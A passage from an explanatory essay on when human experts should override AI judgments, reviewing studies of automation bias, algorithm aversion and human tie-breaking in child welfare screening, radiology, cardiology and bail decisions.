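The best field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software error. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse a social worker should investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by a model from public records. For some families, database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score staff saw was miscalculated.

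De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest.

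Staff did less well when a score was mistakenly high. A high enough score produced a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of the same county, describes this as a slight tendency towards automation bias and the overrides as mostly appropriate. It also found that the staff's decisions produced smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone.

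None of this proves that anyone noticed a wrong score, because a screener who ignored the score and read the family's file would also have investigated more of the children in danger. But the staff's ability to judge a case without the score is a large part of why the overrides worked. The staff had the caller's account and could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's copy was not. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

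### Reasons found after the decision

For years, researchers had little direct evidence of what people say when they reject a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence from recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment for about 12 minutes each. Some teams, chosen at random, could look up a score for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, but they were supposed to form a first view before looking.

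A high score changed just two decisions. Nobody questioned the score when it matched the team's judgment, but when it didn't, the team looked for a flaw in the score instead of reconsidering the case.

Some of the staff's criticisms of the model were correct. It used 460 items of past data but nothing from the new report, so its score could not reflect that a mother had just injured her child. Other criticisms were based on guesses. Staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model didn't use them. One team dismissed a score of 19 because the family's problems "are from the past", although the model used only past data.

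The transcripts don't show who was right. Even at the top score of 20, only 35% of children were later removed from home, so a team could reasonably leave a high-scoring family alone. The team was also judging something different from what the model predicted, since a child can be at risk and need help without needing to leave home. But the meetings give grounds for caution about a team's stated reasons, because a team that examines the score only when it disagrees will find plenty of reasons to disagree, whether or not the score is wrong.

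### What the expert may have that the AI lacks

The people who discovered the faulty database and the half-peeled electrode could learn the facts without relying on the AI's inputs. This independence is probably the most valuable thing a brief inspection can offer.

Recent events are nearly as useful. If a patient started a new drug yesterday, or a farmer flooded a field this morning, a model that works from last month's data cannot reflect the change. But an AI that is still recording may detect the effect, so the expert's advantage can be brief.

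An expert may know relevant facts that are not in the AI's data, such as custody arrangements, treatment already under way, or the earlier images that lead radiologists to dismiss an AI's flag. Of the reasons to override an AI, this is the easiest to exaggerate, because the AI may have the same information in another form. If a prescription record already indicates a diagnosis, for example, an expert who adjusts the AI's conclusion for that diagnosis counts it twice.

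A human's objection about what a picture shows deserves more weight than one about what will happen next, even though the AI often has the same picture. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) note that people can probably tell when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which children are at risk.

If a general-purpose model has described a photograph of a wound, and a nurse objects that the dark edge is the dressing, the overseer should look at the photograph again, even if the model's reasoning is otherwise excellent. One quick check is to show the model the same picture several times, varying the cropping and the wording of the question. If its answer changes, the overseer should trust it less. A stable answer is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

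### A test for a stated reason

When an expert objects to the AI's conclusion, an overseer can ask what fact the expert is relying on, whether the AI could have had access to it, whether it would change the conclusion, and how often such reasons have been right before.

When a person overrides the AI and names a specific fact as the reason, somebody else can check that fact. An overseer can confirm in seconds that an electrode is loose, but has nothing to examine if told only that "the AI doesn't understand this patient."

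A list of the model's inputs is a better source on what information the AI had than the expert, who is often unreliable on this, as the guesses in Colorado show. If the AI accepts new information, the overseer can also give it the fact without the expert's conclusion and see whether its answer changes.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished evidence that *rebuts* a conclusion from evidence that *undercuts* the grounds for it, and whether the fact would change the conclusion depends on which it does. A broken leg rebuts the prediction because it is a reason to expect the professor to stay at home, so the right response is to reverse the prediction. A loose electrode only undercuts the AI's report. It at most returns the probability of fibrillation to the base rate of 13%, so the right response is usually to attach a new electrode and record again.

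| Objection | Could the AI have had the fact? | Effect on the AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "The ECG is normal" | Yes, the monitor was recording at the time | Almost none for paroxysmal fibrillation |
| "An electrode has half peeled off" | Partly, as noise in the signal | Undercuts it, if the electrode was loose during the episodes |
| "The mother has just injured the child" | No, the model had only earlier records | Can outweigh a low score |
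| "The high score is just old history" | Yes, the model has already weighed that history | Little, unless the model is known to overweight it |

The past record then determines how often a reason must be right to justify an override. On a yes-or-no question where both errors are equally bad, it must be right more than half the time. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should dismiss the AI's positive report only when at least 80% sure that it is wrong, but should reject its all-clear whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 20%.

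Few organisations have such a record, and a short one is no better evidence than a small count of disputes. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge and still could not reliably identify which judges were in the best 10%. Grouping overrides by type of reason across all experts gives larger samples than grouping them by person. Someone also has to follow up the overridden cases, for example with another week of monitoring, or the record will include only the outcomes that could be observed after the expert's choice.

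### Experts who can't explain themselves

Requiring experts to name a fact to justify an override is unfair to those who know more than they can say. It would have ruled out the neonatal nurses Kahneman and Klein describe, who recognised infections before they could explain how. It also favours people who produce reasons easily, as the teams in Colorado did.

The bail study shows how to look for such knowledge without asking anyone to explain it. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information the original algorithm had. This model reproduces a judge's usual response to the recorded facts, but leaves out the judge's other knowledge and day-to-day inconsistency. The best judges did better than the model of their decisions, so they were probably adding real knowledge, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they were mostly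 adding noise.

A hospital can treat a nurse's hunch as a signal with a track record, even if the nurse can't explain it. If the nurse has reported that "something is wrong" 30 times, and 18 of those babies turned out to have an infection, the overseer can calculate a likelihood ratio after also counting the babies the nurse didn't flag, both with and without infections.

Agreement among experts might also substitute for a reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) propose training models on experts' past decisions in the kinds of cases where experts consistently agree, and on recorded outcomes in other cases. They warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, which the data alone cannot rule out.

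Most unexplained objections have no record or second expert behind them. They can still justify a check that takes little effort, such as another look at the electrode or a second week of monitoring. Overriding a well-tested AI on a hunch alone is much harder to defend, since many of the judges would have done better to follow the algorithm's advice.

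## How people misweigh machine advice

Most of the bail judges trusted the algorithm too little, but people can also trust a machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite better evidence against it, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject that output even when the machine is the more accurate source. The family doctor could make either mistake. The doctor might prescribe blood thinners after a confident report from the AI, even though the cardiologist has shown that the electrode was loose throughout the flagged episodes. The doctor might also dismiss a sound report because of one normal ECG and a confident letter from the cardiologist. A general warning to trust the AI less would make the first mistake less likely but the second more likely.

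### Following a machine that is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges of a simple flight simulator, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it. A missing alert can therefore mislead people, as can a wrong one. For example, a doctor who gets an all-clear from the heart monitor may stop asking about palpitations.

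*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues produced the same error in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

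| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI, and giving people ten correct suggestions before introducing a 30% error rate was unusually likely to mislead them. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so the drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

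In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by the AI's false marks, particularly since very experienced radiologists did badly on the mammograms.

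Physicians who use language models are vulnerable to automation bias too, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

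The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. That is a large loss given that reading the advice was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better on their own.

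### Being wrong together

A person who agrees with a machine's error hasn't necessarily been misled by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem. In 81 of them, the diagnosis made without AI was also wrong, presumably because the tissue was hard for anyone to read. Only the other 12 were correct diagnoses that became wrong with AI.

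Those 12 readings still matter because pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of the 120. Even if they had been right from the start in all 26, they lost nearly a third of the correct diagnoses they would have made without the wrong prediction. The AI did far more good than harm overall, because pathologists changed from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 477 readings. An overseer who wants to measure automation bias should count changed answers instead of shared errors, which requires a record of what people thought without the AI.

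### When experience confirms the machine's mistake

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad AI once they see how patients fare. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

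The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer was 50 for both. Neither their general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was measurably affected whom they treated.

The physicians' decisions helped to hide the mistake. With the treatment rates above, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" ones would recover, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared overall recoveries would think the AI had been right. A fair comparison would be between treated patients in the two groups, or between untreated ones, but few of the "high" patients went untreated. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either.

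If a family doctor orders further monitoring only for patients whom the AI flags, most new diagnoses will come from flagged patients whether or not the AI is accurate. This is a smaller-scale version of the selective labels problem in bail courts.

### Abandoning a machine that has erred

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the classic experiments on the opposite error. Participants used MBA students' application data to predict how well the students had done. They then chose whether their pay for ten further predictions would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, by themselves, or by both, while others saw no results.

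The model predicted the students' actual results much better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.16. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but the people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it. The same happened in a second task, predicting airline passengers by state, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

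Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people judging a model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had seen the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts differed much less between those who had seen their own errors and those who had not. An overseer who shows a cardiologist every false alarm the AI has raised may therefore lower the cardiologist's trust more than the AI's record justifies.

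Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that seems to contradict this. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and then guessed again. Everyone was told 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The only difference was whether the researchers described the number as coming from an algorithm or from other people. They measured its influence with a simple ratio:

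**weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone whose first guess was 140 pounds would have moved to about 150 after advice from an algorithm and about 147 after the same advice from people. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers predicted the reverse.

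The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, and their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, most people who had seen no results also bet on the model. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as the cardiologist must.

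Whether people prefer AI or a human also depends on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that set out to explain the conflicting findings. According to the analysis, people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. Patients may well want personal treatment when someone decides whether to give them blood thinners, but not when a machine counts their heartbeats. Patients who would rather hear a diagnosis from a doctor are not making an error, but their preference gives the overseer no evidence about whether the doctor or the AI is more often right.

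People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told people that a model's predictions of students' test ranks were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when the limit on adjustments was either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when it was 2. People who were allowed to adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

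Letting people adjust a machine's estimate within limits works for quantities such as a soil's salt content, where a small change can't do much damage. It works less well for a yes-or-no diagnosis such as fibrillation, which a cardiologist can't adjust by 2%. The nearest equivalent might be letting the cardiologist change a stated probability within limits, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Why one's own look counts for too much

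People also give too little weight to advice from humans. Logg and colleagues note that someone who gets an estimate from one randomly chosen person should usually average it with their own, giving it a weight of 50%, but that people typically give it only 30% to 35%. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger suggested that this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but usually see only the adviser's conclusion, so their own opinion seems better supported.

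The cardiologist remembers the regular beats on the trace, the patient's steady pulse and perhaps a reassuring conversation. The AI has 14 days of evidence, but the cardiologist has experienced none of it and sees only a line of text that reads "atrial fibrillation detected". Even an honest person without vanity will favour their own judgement in this position, because they are weighing the reasons they can see.

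Expertise can make people worse at weighing machine advice, because those with good reason to trust their own judgment defer less to the machine, whether it is right or wrong. Experience gave some protection against false AI findings on mammograms and brain scans. But when Logg and colleagues tested national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, the professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

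In a 2023 working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy. The AI's predictions contained useful information but didn't improve accuracy on average. They helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain.

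The researchers compared the radiologists' probabilities with what Bayes' rule would give, and found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, even though both came largely from the same image.

A calculation with the log-odds method shows why these two errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the radiologist and the AI are equally skilled, and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5. A radiologist with both biases counts the AI's log-odds at half their value (an assumed figure) and does not correct for the correlation.

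| | Correct combination | Radiologist with both biases |
|---|---|---|
| Both 80% sure there is disease | 86% | 89% |
| Radiologist 80% sure there is disease, AI 90% sure there is none | 37% | 57% |

When the radiologist and the AI agree, the errors nearly cancel, because the AI's evidence adds only about half its full weight anyway. When they disagree, the radiologist sticks with a diagnosis that is probably wrong. Good performance on routine cases is therefore weak evidence that the radiologist will handle disagreements well.

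### When the person with the final say adds accuracy

Doctors often fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial on decisions about patient care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

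*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

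Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Consider only the disputes in which either the person or the AI is right. Let *p* be the share in which it is the AI, *A* the share of the AI's correct answers that the person adopts, and *R* the share of its wrong answers that the person resists. Then:

**share of disputes decided correctly = p × A + (1 − p) × R**

If *A* and *R* are equal, the share of disputes settled correctly does not depend on *p*. A person who recognises the better answer 64% of the time will settle 64% of disputes correctly, whether the AI is poor or excellent. Always following the AI would settle a share *p* correctly, and always ignoring it would settle 1 − *p*. The person's judgment therefore beats both rules only if the AI is right in between 36% and 64% of disputes. If the AI is right in 80% of them, the person's judgment gives worse results than always following the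 AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

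The table is derived from Chanda and colleagues' counts. "Gave way" means the physician adopted the AI's correct answer or abandoned their own correct answer.

| | Disputes | AI right | Physician gave way | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a source supported the AI | 144 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| Physician thought none did | 75 | 67% | 25% | 53% |
| All | 219 | 78% | 58% | 64% |

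Chanda and colleagues emphasise that wrong advice is dangerous when a source appears to support it. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Still, the physicians in this study more often erred by not accepting correct advice. They gave up 17 correct answers when the AI was wrong and failed to adopt 61 correct answers from the AI. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 87.5% accuracy over all the questions, about five percentage points more than the physicians achieved.

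The physicians were right to treat a supportive source as a good sign, but they reacted to it too strongly. With a supportive source, the AI's chance of being right rose from 67% to 84%, while the physicians' willingness to defer to it rose from 25% to 75%. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its source more favourably. And since everyone answered twice, some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering their first answer.

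More recent trials haven't overturned the general pattern. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (also summarised in *AI Consilium*), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but the collaboration was again not clearly better than the AI alone. Most of these experiments used models far weaker than those available at the end of 2026. A stronger model is right in more disagreements, so a person who is no better at telling when it is wrong has less to contribute.

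### A second reader who knows the first was a machine

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replacing the first reader with an AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the study randomised whether the marks on the image came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. The second reader could accept the marks, dismiss them or add new ones.

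When the second readers knew the AI had gone first, they corrected one of its errors in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. So the radiologists were not deferring to the AI. They were best at rejecting findings they could recognise as harmless. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

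But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. The second reader knew about the AI in seven of these cases and didn't in the other six, so that knowledge doesn't seem to explain the dismissals. Many of these cancers were small or subtle. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's frequent false alarms may have tired the readers, or that its boxes fitted the tumours badly.

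Some extra suspicion was justified. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%, while the human first readers averaged 84.3% sensitivity and 84.5% specificity. A mark from the AI therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, and one from a radiologist about 5.4. A second reader who knew this should have dismissed the AI's marks more readily than a radiologist's, and would have dismissed a few more cancers as a result.

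The second readers' scrutiny didn't fully make up for the weaker first reading. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, which may have made everyone more alert, and the readers didn't have the earlier mammograms they would normally use for comparison.

### What reduces each error

Recording the human judgment first prevents the machine from shaping it. In the experiment on students' test ranks, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own were 8.2 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. The cardiologist should therefore write down a conclusion, with a probability, before opening the AI's report.

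Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may not improve the final decision. Those forecasters were more accurate when they saw the model's forecast first, because the model was better than they were. The physicians in the dermatology study all committed to an answer first, and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. A recorded answer may also be harder to give up when the AI is right. The surest benefit of recording answers first is that it allows a usable count of past disputes.

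Explaining an AI's advice does not always help people judge it. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports no improvement when physicians who had received a biased answer also saw the model's reasoning, though the estimates are very imprecise.

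Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more hopeful result among 101 American radiologists diagnosing 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while a bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly improve it. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that same wrong diagnosis in 80% of cases with the ranked list, but in only about 30% with either the reasoning or the bare diagnosis.

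GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 65% when it ranked diagnoses, so the radiologists did not get equally good advice from each format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, but this restriction also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most. An overseer can reasonably ask for the AI's reasoning to check particular facts, but shouldn't treat a persuasive explanation as further evidence.

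A track record should help with both errors if people get it in a usable form. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw the model's forecasts, their own and the true results side by side, and the experience still turned many of them against the better forecaster. They saw the misses one at a time and had to work out the totals themselves. A cardiologist might do better with a count that compares the AI's errors with the expert's on the same cases, for example that the AI was right in 28 of the last 40 disputes about paroxysmal fibrillation. The experiments didn't test such a summary, so its benefit remains a sensible guess.

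Before they began, the second readers in the mammogram study reviewed ten practice cases and a one-page account of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. This preparation may be why they caught so many of the AI's false alarms. They still missed the 13 cancers, though, and because everyone received the same preparation, the study can't show how much it helped.

Practice helps only if it exposes the machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues began by showing radiologists ten correct suggestions, so the radiologists learned to trust a system that then misled them. A hospital that demonstrates a new AI on its best cases does much the same. General instruction was not enough for the physicians in Pakistan. The physicians who treated fictitious patients got feedback, but that was also not enough, because they saw only the outcome of the treatment they had chosen. Training cases for the cardiologist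 should therefore come with an answer that doesn't depend on the cardiologist's choice, such as a separate panel's existing label for the recording. The cases should include both false alarms and correct reports that look wrong on a short ECG.

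## Arbitration and tie-breaking by another human

If the cardiologist and the AI still disagree, the family doctor can ask a second cardiologist. How much this helps depends partly on what the second cardiologist sees before answering. An *independent tie-breaker* assesses the case without seeing the earlier judgments, so neither side can sway them, but they also can't check either side's reasons. In *arbitration*, further experts see both judgments before deciding.

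### A tie-breaker who doesn't see the AI's answer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment is final. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides alone.

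The researchers used 10 existing data sets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying colon growths, spotting faked videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided together. Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice in all 10 data sets. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and averaged 4.45.

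Four of the data sets also tested explanations of the AI's advice, in 16 versions. Tie-breaking was more accurate than 11 of these, about as accurate as two, and less accurate than three. Those three all came from a task where people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on this task, so a human tie-breaker did little better than chance.

Some of the advantage comes from extra labour, because 20% to 49% of cases needed a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, makes a fairer comparison, against a majority vote among three people. In six data sets, replacing one of the three with an AI raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points and reduced the number of human judgments by 28% to 44%.

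Both papers simulated the tie-breaks, so none of the people knew they were settling a dispute. A specialist who receives only disputed cases will soon realise they are difficult and may judge them differently.

### When tie-breaking beats the AI alone

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent:

**accuracy with a tie-breaker = h × a + h × [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]**

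The first term is the share of cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The expression in square brackets is the share in which they disagree, as in the earlier disagreement formula, and the tie-breaker decides a share *h* of these correctly.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. The first person and the AI are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. The tie-breaker gets 80% of the disagreements right, which adds 20.8%, for a total of 92.8%. This is better than either the person or the AI alone. If people are right only 70% of the time, the total falls to 86.8% (63% plus 23.8%), and the overseer would do better to follow the AI.

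The procedure overrules the AI only when two people independently reject its answer, so it improves on the AI if two people who agree are stronger evidence than the AI is. If each person is 80% accurate, the odds that one of them is right are 4 to 1, and the odds for two who agree are 16 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for an AI that is 90% accurate. If each person is 70% accurate, the odds for two who agree are only about 5.4 to 1.

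| Accuracy of each person | Tie-breaking beats the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Tie-breaking improves on one person working alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Its main practical advantage is therefore that an overseer who doesn't know how good the AI is can adopt it with little risk. But as AI systems improve, more of them will exceed the limits in the table, and a human tie-breaker will then make the final answer less accurate.

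### What seeing the advice changes

People who see an AI's advice after forming their own opinion mostly keep that opinion. Berger and colleagues found that they adopted correct opposing advice in only 34% of cases, whereas tie-breakers, who chose between another person's answer and the AI's, sided with a correct AI in 71%. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for the people who received it as advice.

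Tie-breaking performs better because the AI was right in most disputes. Per 100 cases, on average, it contradicted the person correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 13.

| Who settles the dispute | Right when the AI is right (of 21) | Right when the AI is wrong (of 13) | Total right (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A tie-breaker who doesn't see it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
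| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On these averages, the tie-breakers did no better than always following the AI. But the averages combine very different tasks. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the formula gives 95% accuracy with a tie-breaker. For the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, the formula gives about 70% with a tie-breaker.

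To find out why advised people do worse, Berger and colleagues treated advice-taking as a problem of signal detection. A person who gets contrary advice has to detect whether it is correct. The *hit rate* is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. A function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero, and two numbers then describe the person:

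**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

The first number, *d′*, measures how well the person distinguishes good advice from bad, as it did for radiologists who glimpsed mammograms. The second, *c*, measures general reluctance. It is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

With a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, people given advice have a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. They are poor at recognising good advice and too reluctant to take it. Berger and colleagues blame both weaknesses. Their model correctly predicted whether tie-breaking or advice would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

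The same arithmetic suggests that reluctance explains most of the difference. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.48 and a *c* of about −0.31. They were hardly better than the first experts at telling when the AI was right, but they had no earlier answer to defend. If the AI has the better record, an overseer might gain nearly as much by persuading the first expert to give way more often as by adding a tie-breaker, although the experiments on advice suggest this is hard.

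### Mistakes that people share

When the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers were right 47% of the time, much less often than the formula assumes. People's errors are correlated with the AI's, so a tie-breaker often confirms the AI's mistake. If the errors were independent, tie-breakers would be right just as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose again that people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, but that the second person repeats the first one's answer in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. Accuracy then falls from 92.8% to 86.4%, which is worse than the AI alone, because the tie-breaker too often supports the first person when that person is wrong.

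*The hybrid confirmation tree* examines such correlations more generally. When people's answers closely resemble each other's but not the AI's, an AI that is slightly less accurate than people can still be more useful than another person. But this resemblance also makes it harder for a human tie-breaker to improve on an AI that is more accurate than people. When everyone's answers are nearly the same, tie-breaking can't beat both the AI and the human vote at any level of accuracy. The photograph experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that two people's answers usually resemble each other more than a person's answers resemble a program's.

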